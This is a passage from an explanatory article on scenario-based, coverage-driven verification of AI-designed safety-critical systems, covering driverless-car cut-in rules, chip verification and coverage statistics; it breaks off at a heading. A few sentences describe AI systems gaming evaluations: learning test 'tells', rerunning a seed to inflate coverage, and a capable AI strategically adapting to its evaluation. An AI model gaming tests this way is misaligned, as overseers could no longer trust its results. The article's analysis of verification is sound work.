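# Scenario-based, coverage-driven verification and validation of AI-designed safety-critical systems

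## What verification means for a system designed by AI

Scenario-based, coverage-driven verification is a method for finding dangerous faults in complex machines before the machines reach the public. Engineers describe the kinds of situation a machine may meet, generate many varied tests from those descriptions, and run most of them in simulation. Software checks the machine's behaviour in each test, and the engineers record which kinds of situation they have tried. Chip designers developed the approach in the 1990s, and makers of driverless cars later adopted it. It matters more now because AI produces a growing share of the designs that need checking.

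An automated car is travelling at a steady speed when a slower vehicle in the next lane moves into the gap ahead. Engineers call this a cut-in. The car has to detect the other vehicle and slow down, but if the gap is short enough, braking cannot prevent a crash. The car is a safety-critical system, meaning that its failure can injure or kill people.

A specification is a statement of what a system must do. For cut-ins there is an unusually exact one in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the terms for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU and which the Commission has since amended. The rule relies on the time to collision: the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. The relevant moment comes when the intruding vehicle is more than 30 centimetres into the lane. Under the 2022 text the car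 had to avoid a crash whenever the time to collision at that moment was above

v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the closing speed, β the car's strongest braking (6 metres per second squared), ρ the delay before braking starts (0.1 seconds) and τ the time the brakes need to reach full force (0.3 seconds). At a closing speed of 30 km/h the threshold comes to 0.94 seconds, a gap of about 8 metres. At 60 km/h it is 1.64 seconds, or about 27 metres. The duty applied only if the other vehicle had been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, and bad weather did not relax it. For a shuttle with standing passengers the Commission assumed much gentler braking when another vehicle cuts in, which raised the threshold at 60 km/h to 3.63 seconds. More collisions then count as unavoidable, presumably so that fewer passengers are thrown to the floor. Even a formula like this one contains a decision about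 whose injuries to risk.

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specified system is the one people need. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the difference as building the system correctly versus building the right system. A car that stops in time in every case above the 0.94-second threshold passes verification on this point. Validation covers whether that threshold is right and whether the car may brake so hard that the driver behind runs into it. Practitioners usually call the two together V&V.

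A scenario describes a situation that unfolds over time, and engineers can generate many specific tests from it. Zenzic's *Consumer Safety Confidence Framework* (2022) describes a British track trial of automated lane keeping in which the test car drove at 60 km/h and a slower car in the adjacent lane moved into its lane at a set distance ahead. The distance and the slower car's speed are variables in the scenario, and each pair of values gives one test. In a simulator, engineers can also replace the slower car with a motorcycle, lower the sun or wet the road. A checker is the rule or program that determines whether the car behaved acceptably. In this scenario, it must calculate the time to collision before counting a crash as a failure, because the crash may have been unavoidable for any car if that time was below a threshold.

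Coverage measures how much of a defined set of situations the tests have exercised. Suppose a team decides to test six closing speeds, day and night, three road surfaces and three types of intruding vehicle. The combinations make a coverage map of 108 buckets, one of which might be "motorcycle, 30 km/h, at night, on a wet road". One run in each bucket gives 100 per cent coverage, while ten thousand runs with the same type of intruding vehicle at the same speed on a dry road by day give less than 1 per cent. Coverage therefore measures the variety of the tests. The checker determines whether each run passes, so a team can reach 100 per cent coverage with a car that crashes in half the buckets.

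The figure doesn't account for anything absent from the map. *SCOUT* (2025), a paper on tools for assessing coverage in driving, defines coverage as the degree to which a dataset includes all possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to operate. Nobody has a list of all possible hazards, so in practice teams measure against the list they have. The 108 buckets include no failed camera, no curve in the road and no country that drives on the left. There is also no agreed way to choose the dimensions. The literature review in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites work which found that existing ways of picking test parameters lack a systematic method for determining meaningful coverage.

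Coverage-driven verification combines these pieces in a loop of generating varied tests, checking them automatically, measuring coverage, and aiming the next tests at the gaps. Yoav Hollander, an Israeli engineer whose writing comes up often in this subject, was one of its originators. He began developing e, a language for generating chip tests, in 1992 and founded a company to sell the software in 1995, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Yoav Hollander*. The chip-software firm Cadence acquired that company, by then named Verisity, a decade later, and in early 2018 Hollander and two partners founded Foretellix to do similar work for autonomous vehicles, according to Sinai (2020) in *Autonomous vehicle vision edging closer to reality with verification by Israel's Foretellix*. Foretellix sells verification tools and test content to makers of autonomous machines, so Hollander, its chief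 technology officer, has a commercial interest in the view that AI-designed systems need a great deal of verification.

Hollander (2015) defined verification more loosely than textbooks do, as finding bugs or unintended consequences before they "annoy a customer / destroy a project / kill somebody". This definition includes failures where the system does what its specification requires but the specification is wrong, which Hollander calls spec bugs. It also makes verification a matter of degree. Hollander's *Spec bugs* (2025), a set of slides on current practice, describes verification as never complete, with engineers aiming to remove as much risk per week as their computers and staff allow. On a typical Monday, they review the weekend's simulated runs, look for areas with little coverage, sort the failures, adjust the scenarios and checkers, and start the next batch.

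Scenario testing is one of several kinds of evidence. It can reach rare and dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk, but its results hold only for the scenarios the engineers tried, and only to the extent that the simulator resembles the road. Statistics from real operation, such as deaths per hour of driving, measure what people care about, but they build up slowly, and the public bears the risk in the meantime. A formal proof is a mathematical demonstration, usually checked by computer, that a model of a system has a stated property in every case, including cases no test would have reached. It does not establish any other property, or that the real system matches the model.

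A safety case brings such evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is central to the first global rules for fully automated driving, which a United Nations forum adopted on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and real-world trials that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and must keep monitoring it in service. The standard is a competent human driver. The law firm Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft set no numerical performance thresholds, so much depends on the quality of each manufacturer's argument.

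### Three senses of "AI-designed"

"AI-designed" can refer to two things that already exist, a trained driving system and code or circuits that a language model wrote, or to a whole machine that a future AI would design.

Engineers build a trained driving system by gathering examples and running a training procedure that adjusts a neural network's internal numbers until its outputs fit those examples. No programmer writes out the driving behaviour. In today's driverless cars, by Hollander's account, AI does most of the perception, prediction, planning and control, while a rule-based part, mostly conventional C++ code, monitors it and takes over as a backup. Some developers train the system end to end, so that it has almost no separate components. They often begin with hardly any specification beyond "Imitate good human drivers, but drive even safer", and the scenarios and checks they add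 later serve as the specification. According to the National Academies, training examples take the place of the written functional specification for learned components in general. Since nobody can collect an example of every possible input, that specification is always incomplete. The same study concluded in 2025 that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because they rest on statistical assumptions that discount rare events, such as a car cutting in so close that braking can barely prevent a collision.

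Language models write code and circuits of a familiar kind, which an engineer can in principle read. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an AI agent that turned a 219-word requirements document into a complete processor design in 12 hours, including the tests and the final layout file that a chip factory needs. The processor was roughly as fast as a low-end Intel laptop chip from 2011. It would become safety-critical if a manufacturer put it in a brake controller. Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) reported that the successor system had built a more complex chip, an accelerator for running AI models, in 80 hours. The developers list the need for a very precise specification among the limitations of the first version. They also explain that checking matters even more for chips than for software because the masks for printing one of the most advanced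 chips cost over $30 million a set, and the manufacturer pays before the first chip exists.

No AI has yet designed a whole safety-critical machine, including its sensors, mechanics, electronics and software, from a request such as "build something that does this job". Foretellix's *The V&V method* proposed in 2025 that a future advanced AI should build and verify bounded machines of this kind instead of acting on the world directly. Hollander's *Coverage driven alignment* treats this as more ambitious than applying the same verification techniques to present-day models.

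### What changes when AI is the designer

According to the National Academies, safety analysis depends on correct and complete knowledge of the system. In an emergency brake that people programmed, an engineer can find the line that computes the time to collision and see what happens next. A trained network may contain no such line. Engineers also can't inspect a system part by part when it has almost no separate parts. Some developers have the network produce explanations that people can read, but Hollander regards these explanations as suspect. Formal proof is of limited help, so verification has to rely on testing. Methods exist for proving that small changes to an image will not alter a network's answer, but the Academies report that they do not scale to large networks, and nobody knows how to define mathematically what it means for a picture to contain a car.

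A system that nobody understands may pass its tests for the wrong reason. The Academies mention an image classifier that told bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. A driving network could similarly learn to brake in response to a flashing indicator, and do well in every test where the other driver signals. Varying the signal as well as the distance would expose the fault, but only if someone had included signalling in the coverage map. AI-written code is less of a problem because people can read it, but a team that receives a processor design after 12 hours still has to decide how many weeks to spend reading it.

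Frequent new versions make it harder to verify a vehicle with statistics from the road. The European Commission suggested an indicative target for market introduction of one death per ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour). To show with 95 per cent confidence that a vehicle meets that target, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death, which would take a thousand cars driving day and night nearly three and a half years. If the manufacturer retrains the network every month, most of those hours will come from versions that are no longer on the road. The manufacturer could argue that the versions are similar enough to pool their hours, but similarity is hard to establish for a system nobody can read, and Hollander advises verifying each new version in full because improvements often bring new faults. Scenario testing has a clear advantage because computers can run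 an existing library of scenarios on a new version over a weekend.

That advantage shrinks if the designer has already used the library. When engineers find that a trained car handles cut-ins badly, they train it on more cut-ins, by day and night, at high and low speeds, on straight roads and curves. Hollander calls such training a continuation of verification because it uses the same techniques for generating variety. Similarly, developers increasingly give a code-generating model an automatic test system, and the model revises its code until the tests pass. In both cases the tests have helped shape the design, so a good score on them is weaker evidence than the same score on tests the designer never had.

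Hollander thinks the pressure is mostly healthy. If the tests are varied enough and penalise bad shortcuts every time, the system will often learn what people wanted, not just how to pass the tests. Hollander, a practitioner, supports this judgement with examples of shortcuts that better tests could have caught, but not with measurements. The Academies say a separate team should write its own requirements for test data and collect that data itself. This keeps the test data separate from the training data, but if both teams use the same simulator, both sets of data may share its quirks. For example, if every simulated vehicle that is about to cut in first appears at the same distance, a network can learn to predict cut-ins from that distance.

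For these reasons, engineers who stop finding new cut-in failures after months of testing cannot easily tell why. The remaining risk may have become acceptable. The tests may also have stopped exploring new situations, or may contain some "tell" to which the system responds, as Hollander points out in *When is misalignment just a bug*. The essay adds that a highly capable AI may be adapting strategically to the evaluation itself. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and 100 per cent coverage is compatible with each of them.

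## 1990s to 2000s: random tests and coverage in chip design

Chip engineers originally wrote their tests by hand. In these directed tests, the engineer picks an input, works out the correct output and has the simulator check that the design produces it. This works as long as somebody can list the cases that matter. Hollander, on the Foretellix blog, uses an arithmetic unit to show how quickly the list grows. The unit takes two 32-bit numbers and a 2-bit code that selects addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Those 66 bits allow about 74 billion billion different inputs, and a simulator trying a billion of them every second would need more than 2,300 years. An arithmetic unit is also one of the simpler parts of a processor, because its output depends only on the current input. The behavior of a memory cache or a network router also depends on earlier inputs, so engineers have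 to test sequences of inputs, and the number of possible sequences is unlimited.

Hand-written tests also cover only the situations engineers think of, and the designer has often thought of the same ones. A chip is more likely to fail when a combination of events occurs that nobody considered, such as a buffer filling up just as the circuit behind it changes state. *Perspectives on Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review that compares safety methods across industries, describes pseudo-random test generation as a key technique for finding unanticipated faults.

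Unguided random inputs do badly too. Suppose the arithmetic unit multiplies by looking up the answer in a table when both numbers are between 0 and 63, and uses a slower circuit otherwise. If every input is equally likely, the chance that a million runs use the table even once is about one in 18 billion, and the chance that either number is ever zero is about one in 2,000. Hollander thinks copying the mix of inputs from real use is also a bad way to find bugs, and would rather aim the runs at places where the engineers suspect trouble. If they suspect two small areas, each might get 30 per cent of the runs, with the remaining 40 per cent going to everything else in case the suspicions are wrong.

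Hollander's language e gave engineers a convenient way to express such choices. The engineering association IEEE (2019), which publishes the standard for e, describes it as a language for automating the verification of a design against its specification. A program in e models the design's surroundings, including the errors the design has to withstand. It also generates the inputs, checks the responses and measures coverage. The first edition of the standard, IEEE 1647, came out in April 2006, according to Design & Reuse's *IEEE Ratifies First Open 'e' Language Standard for Verifying Complex System-on-Chip Designs* (2006). The active edition dates from 2019.

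### The loop, step by step

Engineers begin by writing constraints, the rules that every generated input has to satisfy. For the arithmetic unit, a constraint might limit both numbers to the range from 62 to 66, to look for mistakes at the edge of the multiplication table, but allow any operation. A program then picks random values that satisfy all the constraints at once, a method called constrained random generation. A random-number function alone isn't enough because the parts of an input depend on each other. For example, the length field of a data packet has to match its actual length, unless the engineers want to test a corrupt packet. Engineers can also state preferences, known in e as soft constraints, which the generator follows unless a stricter rule forbids it. Each run starts from a seed, a number that fixes all the random choices, so anyone can repeat a run that failed.

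Nobody has worked out the right answer to a random input in advance, so the checker has to do it. For processors, engineers often use a golden reference model. *SoK* (Murali, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of a closely related technique called hardware fuzzing, describes this as a fast, high-level model that omits the chip's low-level details but accurately tracks everything a programmer could see. The same instructions run on the simulated chip and on the model, and any difference points to a bug in one of them. Engineers have to write the model from the specification, because a model based on the chip's own code will repeat the chip's mistakes and the comparison will miss them. Murali and colleagues list reliable and scalable reference models among the field's unmet needs. Engineers also write assertions, short rules such as "a full buffer never accepts another packet", which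 the simulator checks throughout the run.

While the tests run, the simulator also records two main kinds of coverage. Engineers write chip designs as source code, much like software, and code coverage measures how much of that code the tests have exercised. Statement coverage is the share of statements that ran, and branch coverage is the share of possible "if" outcomes that occurred. Functional coverage is the share of situations on the engineers' own list that have occurred. To define it, an engineer names an event, such as the start of an arithmetic operation, chooses which attributes to record when it happens, and divides each attribute's values into buckets. Hollander's buckets for each number in the arithmetic unit include zero, the largest and smallest possible values, small negatives and large negatives. Testing one value from a bucket will seldom reveal every bug that values in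 that bucket can trigger, so each run in the "small negative" bucket should use a new small negative number.

Hollander points out that tests can reach 100 per cent code coverage on a chip whose designer forgot half the required functions, because missing code cannot count as untested. Functional coverage would catch this omission if the engineers had taken their buckets from the specification, since the buckets for the missing functions would stay empty. There would be no bucket for the multiplication table, which the specification does not mention, but code coverage would show that the table's code had never run. Engineers therefore use both. Code coverage spread slowly, even though tools can extract it automatically. Siemens (2013) reports that 48 per cent of the industry used it in 2007 and 70 per cent in 2012, although the technology had existed since the early 1990s.

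A cross has one bucket for each combination of values of two or more attributes. If a circuit has five internal states and its buffer can be full or not full, the cross has ten buckets. Hollander writes that coverage should be "a reflection of our fears". Engineers who follow this rule define the cross only if they suspect that the state and the buffer affect each other.

Next the engineers work out why some buckets are empty. Some combinations are impossible, so the engineers remove them from the coverage map, but if they remove a possible combination by mistake, they hide a real situation and raise the coverage figure. In other cases, a constraint is too strict and stops the generator from producing the combination. The rest are hard to reach. Engineers can control the buffer and the state only through the inputs, and inputs that fill the buffer may also make some of the five states unlikely.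 They might write new constraints that speed up incoming traffic and slow outgoing traffic, then run another batch.

Over a project, coverage typically climbs, levels off, and climbs again when engineers write scenarios aimed at the gaps. Sometimes it drops suddenly because engineers learn from a bug that the map is missing a situation and add buckets for it. The lower figure is then more informative. Engineers have long tried to automate the search for empty buckets. According to Hollander, few of these tools came into wide use, but AI now does part of the work. A program rewarded for repeated visits to a bucket can raise its score without testing anything new, by rerunning one successful test with the same seed.

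### How "100 per cent" depends on the map

Suppose a chip has ten settings with five possible values each. The full cross has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 buckets, and filling them at one second per test would take 113 days. A common shortcut, all-pairs testing, requires only that every value of each setting occur at least once with every value of every other setting. There are 45 ways to choose two settings out of ten, and 25 combinations of values for each choice, so this map has 1,125 buckets.

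Each test gives all ten settings a value and so covers 45 pairs at once. If the values are random and equally likely, a test misses any particular pair with probability 24/25. After n tests, the expected number of empty buckets is

1,125 × (24/25)ⁿ

This comes to about 146 after 50 tests, 19 after 100 and 0.3 after 200. The first 50 tests fill 979 buckets and the last 100 fill about 19, so coverage levels off even in this simple case. After 200 tests the team has roughly a 70 per cent chance of being able to report 100 per cent coverage of pairs. Yet those tests have tried at most 200 of the 9,765,625 full combinations, or about 0.002 per cent. Other maps give other figures for the same tests:

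| What the map counts | Buckets | Average share filled by 200 random tests |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 50 | 100% |
| Pairs of values | 1,125 | 99.97% |
| Groups of three | 15,000 | 80% |
| Groups of four | 131,250 | 27% |
| All ten values together | 9,765,625 | 0.002% |

The difference matters more when bugs depend on many settings at once. If a bug appears whenever two settings have particular values, one test in 25 triggers it on average, and 200 tests will almost certainly do so. If it takes five particular values, only one test in 3,125 triggers it on average, and 200 tests have about a 6 per cent chance. A team that covers only pairs is assuming that bugs of the second kind are rare or harmless, and the 99.97 per cent figure doesn't show whether that is true.

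The team can also reach 100 per cent sooner by making the buckets coarser. If it groups the two lowest values of each setting as "low" and the other three as "high", 40 random tests will almost always cover every pair. As with the cut-in map, the figures also leave out any setting that nobody listed.

### Whether higher coverage means more bugs found

The best-known study of this question examined code coverage in ordinary software. For *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) took five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines and made 31,000 test suites by drawing tests at random from the developers' own collections. They measured how well each suite found faults by counting how many mutants it caught. A mutant is a copy of a program with one small deliberate change, such as a reversed condition. Suites with higher coverage caught more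 mutants, with rank correlations from 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 means that coverage and mutants caught put the suites in the same order. But these suites also contained more tests. Among suites of equal size the correlation was only low to moderate, and for one program, the date library Joda Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested parts of a program but should not be used as a target.

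At the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues reported nearly the opposite. Across 250 Java projects, coverage correlated strongly with the share of mutants caught, and suite size added nothing to the prediction. Gopinath and Holmes later joined Chen and others to try to resolve the conflict in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020). Using 231 real faults, they found that coverage, fault detection and the number of tests all rise together. They argued that researchers should not hold size fixed, since large suites with low coverage and small suites with high coverage hardly exist in practice. This seems right for a team deciding whether to write more tests. But a team limited to a certain number of runs still has to choose among suites of equal size, and for that choice Holmes's 2014 result is discouraging.

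Inozemtseva and Holmes acknowledged that their suites rarely reached very high coverage, and that some earlier studies had found an effect only at that level. Consistent with those studies, a later experiment by Chekam and colleagues found that fault detection rose significantly only once coverage was high, according to the summary in *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026). Checkers also matter. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) cites work by Zhang and Mesbah, which found that the number of assertions and the share of code they check both correlate strongly with test effectiveness. This is expected, because a test that runs a faulty line without checking the result raises coverage but does not detect the fault.

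Language models now write many tests, but they can mistake a bug for the intended behaviour and write a test that requires it. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examined more than 100,000 tests that 11 models wrote for 318 pieces of Java code with known bugs. When the models worked from the corrected code, those whose tests reached higher branch coverage also caught more of the bugs, with a correlation of 0.86, but among suites from any single model the correlation was typically below 0.2. When the models worked from the buggy code, coverage was almost useless for predicting how many bugs the tests would catch, because the models often mistook the bug for the intended behaviour. In one case, a faulty function treated two identical pieces of text as different because the program stored them in different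 formats, and the model's test required that result.

Some regulators already require a certain level of coverage. The aviation standard DO-178B requires tests of the most critical aircraft software to reach full modified condition/decision coverage, meaning they show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Inozemtseva and Holmes found that a similar measure was little more informative than counting the statements executed, and suggested that the rule may raise costs without necessarily improving quality. Zhao and colleagues found larger differences between coverage types in tests written by language models, and recommend reporting several types, including strict ones.

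*Encarsia* (Bölcskei, Solt and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable experiment on processors. The researchers studied 177 real bugs in open-source processors and found that they could model them all as either a faulty condition or a mix-up between two signals. They then planted bugs of both kinds in three processors and tested whether existing fuzzers, programs that generate and mutate random tests, could find them. Two of these fuzzers use coverage to steer their tests. According to the project page, each found 41.67 per cent of the bugs, and each found the same bugs with coverage feedback switched off. A third fuzzer, which uses no such feedback, found 40 per cent and was much faster. The researchers guess that coverage is a poor guide because so many parts of a chip operate at once that nearly any input raises it.

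*When Fuzzing Meets Understanding* (2026) reports a less negative result for a fuzzer called ChipFuzzer. It found 5.6 per cent of the bugs when steered by coverage alone, 38.9 per cent when steered by knowledge of past bugs, and 61.1 per cent when steered by both. Coverage therefore added 22 percentage points when combined with knowledge of past bugs. Using both is close to Hollander's advice to aim the runs at suspicious areas.

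Both experiments used coverage that tools extract from the design automatically. Their results apply less to functional coverage, because engineers choose its buckets based on where they suspect bugs, so its value depends on how good those suspicions are. For code coverage, the studies justify treating a low figure as a warning, since tests cannot find bugs in code they never run, but they give much less reason to be reassured by a high figure.

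### First-silicon success

The chip industry also publishes how often its projects achieve first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version of a chip is fit for production. Otherwise the company has to correct the design and manufacture it again, which engineers call a respin. Siemens, which sells software for designing and verifying chips, regularly surveys projects with Wilson Research Group. According to Siemens' *Part 12*, an article on the 2022 survey, the success rate had been about 30 per cent for some 20 years, but that survey put it at 24 per cent. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) gives 14.4 per cent for 2024 and 5 per cent for 2026.

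Part of the drop since 2022 may come from a change in how the survey recruited participants. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that until 2022 Siemens recruited from industry lists, including members of its own training site, and that since 2024 an outside provider has supplied the participants. It advises caution when comparing results across that change. However, Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* for 2024 still describes recruitment from industry lists. The 2024 and 2026 surveys are easier to compare, but their samples are modest. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* counts 320 participants from relevant projects, so 5 per cent is about 16 people.

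A respin can also have causes other than a logic bug that the tests missed. Semiconductor Engineering's *ASIC/IC Trends With A Focus On Factors Of Silicon Success* attributes an earlier decline to signals that arrive too early or too late, voltage drops and problems where analogue and digital circuits meet, while functional flaws had become less common since 2012. In the 2022 survey, nearly half of the smallest designs needed a respin because of analogue problems. More coverage in a logic simulator would not have prevented most of these. Caroline Trippel, a computer scientist at Stanford, takes the 2024 figure to mean that critical bugs reach first silicon in over 85 per cent of hardware projects, and she expects AI-written designs to make this worse. Her reading of the figure is correct only if "bugs" includes timing, power and analogue faults.

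The companies and their chips have changed as well. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the decline is especially steep among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips and now design their own. The chips contain more processors and run more software, and some failures appear only when all the parts operate together. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* warns that a product can fail under real operating conditions even after its team has filled the coverage map and proved the formal properties. When that happens, the map has left out the interactions that caused the failure. Harry Foster, who leads the surveys at Siemens, says the 2026 study does not establish that any single factor causes the lower success rate.

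Comparisons within a single survey come closer to testing the method. Siemens' *Conclusion* (2017) reports that 33 per cent of projects in 2016 succeeded the first time, and that success was more likely among those that had adopted more advanced verification techniques. The 2014 survey found that, unexpectedly, smaller designs succeeded less often than larger ones. Foster (2015) noted that teams working on smaller designs used fewer of the advanced techniques and had fewer verification engineers per designer, and suggested this as a possible reason. These results are only weak evidence for the method, since a company that can afford advanced verification can probably also afford better designers and more time. Foster also concluded from the 2016 data that a formal safety process does not necessarily ensure quality, though safety features also make a chip harder to verify.

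In the 2026 survey, verification takes up about half of project time, yet nearly every chip still needs more than one version. These success rates show that faults often get past verification. They can't show how many faults coverage-driven verification prevents, because nobody knows how the same projects would have gone without it.

Coverage is only part of the reason that billions of chips work. *Perspectives on Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* attributes the industry's success largely to engineers building chips from separately verified components. They combine the components according to formal mathematical rules, then check the combination using a simpler model that leaves out what they have already verified, so they do not have to use random tests of a whole processor to look for faults in each transistor.

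## 2015 to 2021: scenarios and coverage for driverless cars

The companies that built the first driverless cars relied heavily on testing them on public roads, with a trained person ready to take over. Google's fleet of 55 cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015 and had 11 crashes, none of them fatal. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 analysis for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much such a record can prove. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would almost certainly have covered Google's distance without a death too.

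### How far a car would have to drive

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of a fatal crash in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. The chance that it drives n miles without a fatal crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. A dangerous car can be lucky for a while, so statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n the solution is very close to −ln(0.05)/n, which is

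p ≈ 3/n

After n clean miles, engineers can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/n. A car with a higher rate would have had less than a one in twenty chance of driving n clean miles.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show in this way that a driverless car is at least as safe as the average human driver. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years. If one person died, the 3 in the formula would become 4.7, and the distance would grow to about 435 million miles.

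Measuring the death rate takes much longer than putting an upper limit on it. To estimate the rate to within 20 per cent, a fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, since (1.96/0.2)² = 96. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. A safer fleet would need even longer because its deaths would be further apart. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a little under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet's injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

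A fleet of 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in less than seven weeks, but then 10,000 cars of unproven safety would be on the road. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) acknowledges that it could be impossible to gauge the safety of driverless cars accurately until a great many are in use.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has now driven almost that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo does not yet compare deaths separately because the mileage is too low for a statistically significant result. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about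 three deaths over this distance, so even a record with none would fall just short of showing with 95 per cent confidence that Waymo's cars have a lower death rate.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers reviewed reports of 736 crashes of automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and picked out those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. Injury crashes were 81 per cent rarer, close to Waymo's own figure of 82 per cent. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but its competitors don't, so outsiders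 can't calculate the competitors' crash rates.

The study did not cover freeways, where 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Driverless cars also sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which an airbag inflated were also 82 per cent rarer. Empty cars are therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference. Waymo's own comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of its cities gets much snow.

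The mileage is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been safer than human drivers on city streets. It is weaker evidence about any one software version, because Waymo pools the miles from all versions and evaluates each new one separately before release. The overall reduction of 82 per cent in crashes can also hide a weakness. Waymo had 12 airbag crashes at intersections, compared with an expected 241 for human drivers, but 34 front-to-rear crashes, compared with an expected 57. Many of the 34 may be other drivers running into a Waymo, because the figures count crashes regardless of fault, but a safety engineer would want to know how many were.

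### From a description to a single run

Most miles are uneventful, so a car can drive a very long way before it meets many close cut-ins. In a simulator or on a track, engineers can start with the cut-in. To do this for thousands of situations, they needed a common way of describing them. Menzel and colleagues proposed one with three levels of detail in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018).

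A functional scenario is a description in words: "On a motorway, a slower vehicle in the next lane moves into the gap ahead of the car." Engineers, lawyers and regulators can all read it and object that something is missing. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range. A concrete scenario picks one value from each range. The numbers in this example are illustrative:

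| Parameter | Range in the logical scenario | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car under test | 60 to 120 km/h | 100 km/h | 100 km/h |
| Closing speed | 10 to 60 km/h | 30 km/h | 30 km/h |
| Gap when the other vehicle is 30 cm into the lane | 5 to 60 m | 12 m | 7 m |
| Sideways speed of the other vehicle | 0.5 to 2 m/s | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Resulting time to collision | | 1.44 s | 0.84 s |

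*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) uses the definition in ISO/PAS 21448, an early version of a car-safety standard, under which a concrete scenario becomes a test case when engineers add a criterion for passing it. Under the 2022 EU formula, the threshold at a closing speed of 30 km/h is 0.94 seconds, so a crash in run A is a failure, but a crash in run B would not be.

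Speeds and distances vary continuously, so one logical scenario contains an infinite number of concrete ones. Testing just ten values for each of the four parameters takes 10,000 runs, most of which would be a poor use of computer time. If a program picks gaps and closing speeds uniformly at random from the table, about 13 per cent of the runs fall below the EU threshold. Another 8 per cent are less than half a second above it, where a slightly slow reaction causes a crash that the rule counts as a failure. In the remaining 79 per cent, the car has time to spare. Engineers looking for faults would concentrate their runs on the 8 per cent, just as chip engineers concentrate theirs on the edges of a multiplication table.

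Even a run with fixed parameters can turn out differently than planned. If the car under test detects the other vehicle early and slows down, the gap at the cut-in may be 20 metres when the engineers asked for 12. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) separates two meanings of "concrete" that researchers had confused. A concrete scenario can be one with fixed values for all its attributes, or one with a fixed path for every vehicle. If a test fixes every path, the other vehicles can't react to the car under test. Fixing only the attributes is more realistic, but the engineers then have to measure what actually happened before they count the run towards a coverage bucket.

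To generate runs automatically, engineers must write their scenarios in a machine-readable language. ASAM, an association of carmakers and their suppliers, publishes two such languages under the name OpenSCENARIO. OpenSCENARIO XML suits exact instructions, such as a lane change four seconds after the start. OpenSCENARIO DSL, which ASAM first released in 2022 as OpenSCENARIO 2.0, suits descriptions that leave choices open. It draws on a language that Foretellix published in 2019 and closely resembles Hollander's e. An engineer writing a cut-in scenario names the vehicles, states which of their actions happen in sequence and which at the same time, and adds constraints, such as that the other vehicle must start ahead of the car and end up in its lane. A tool then chooses the values, including a suitable stretch of road. The engineer can also combine the cut-in with a second scenario, such as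 a breakdown further ahead, and list in the same file the quantities to record for coverage.

The operational design domain sets the outer limits of the ranges. A car that may drive only on motorways in dry weather needs no buckets for snow or zebra crossings. It still needs scenarios at the limits, such as a sudden shower, because the car must detect that it is leaving its domain and respond safely. A narrow domain also makes a high coverage figure easier to reach, so 95 per cent for a motorway system is not comparable to 95 per cent for a city taxi.

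### Coverage of the road

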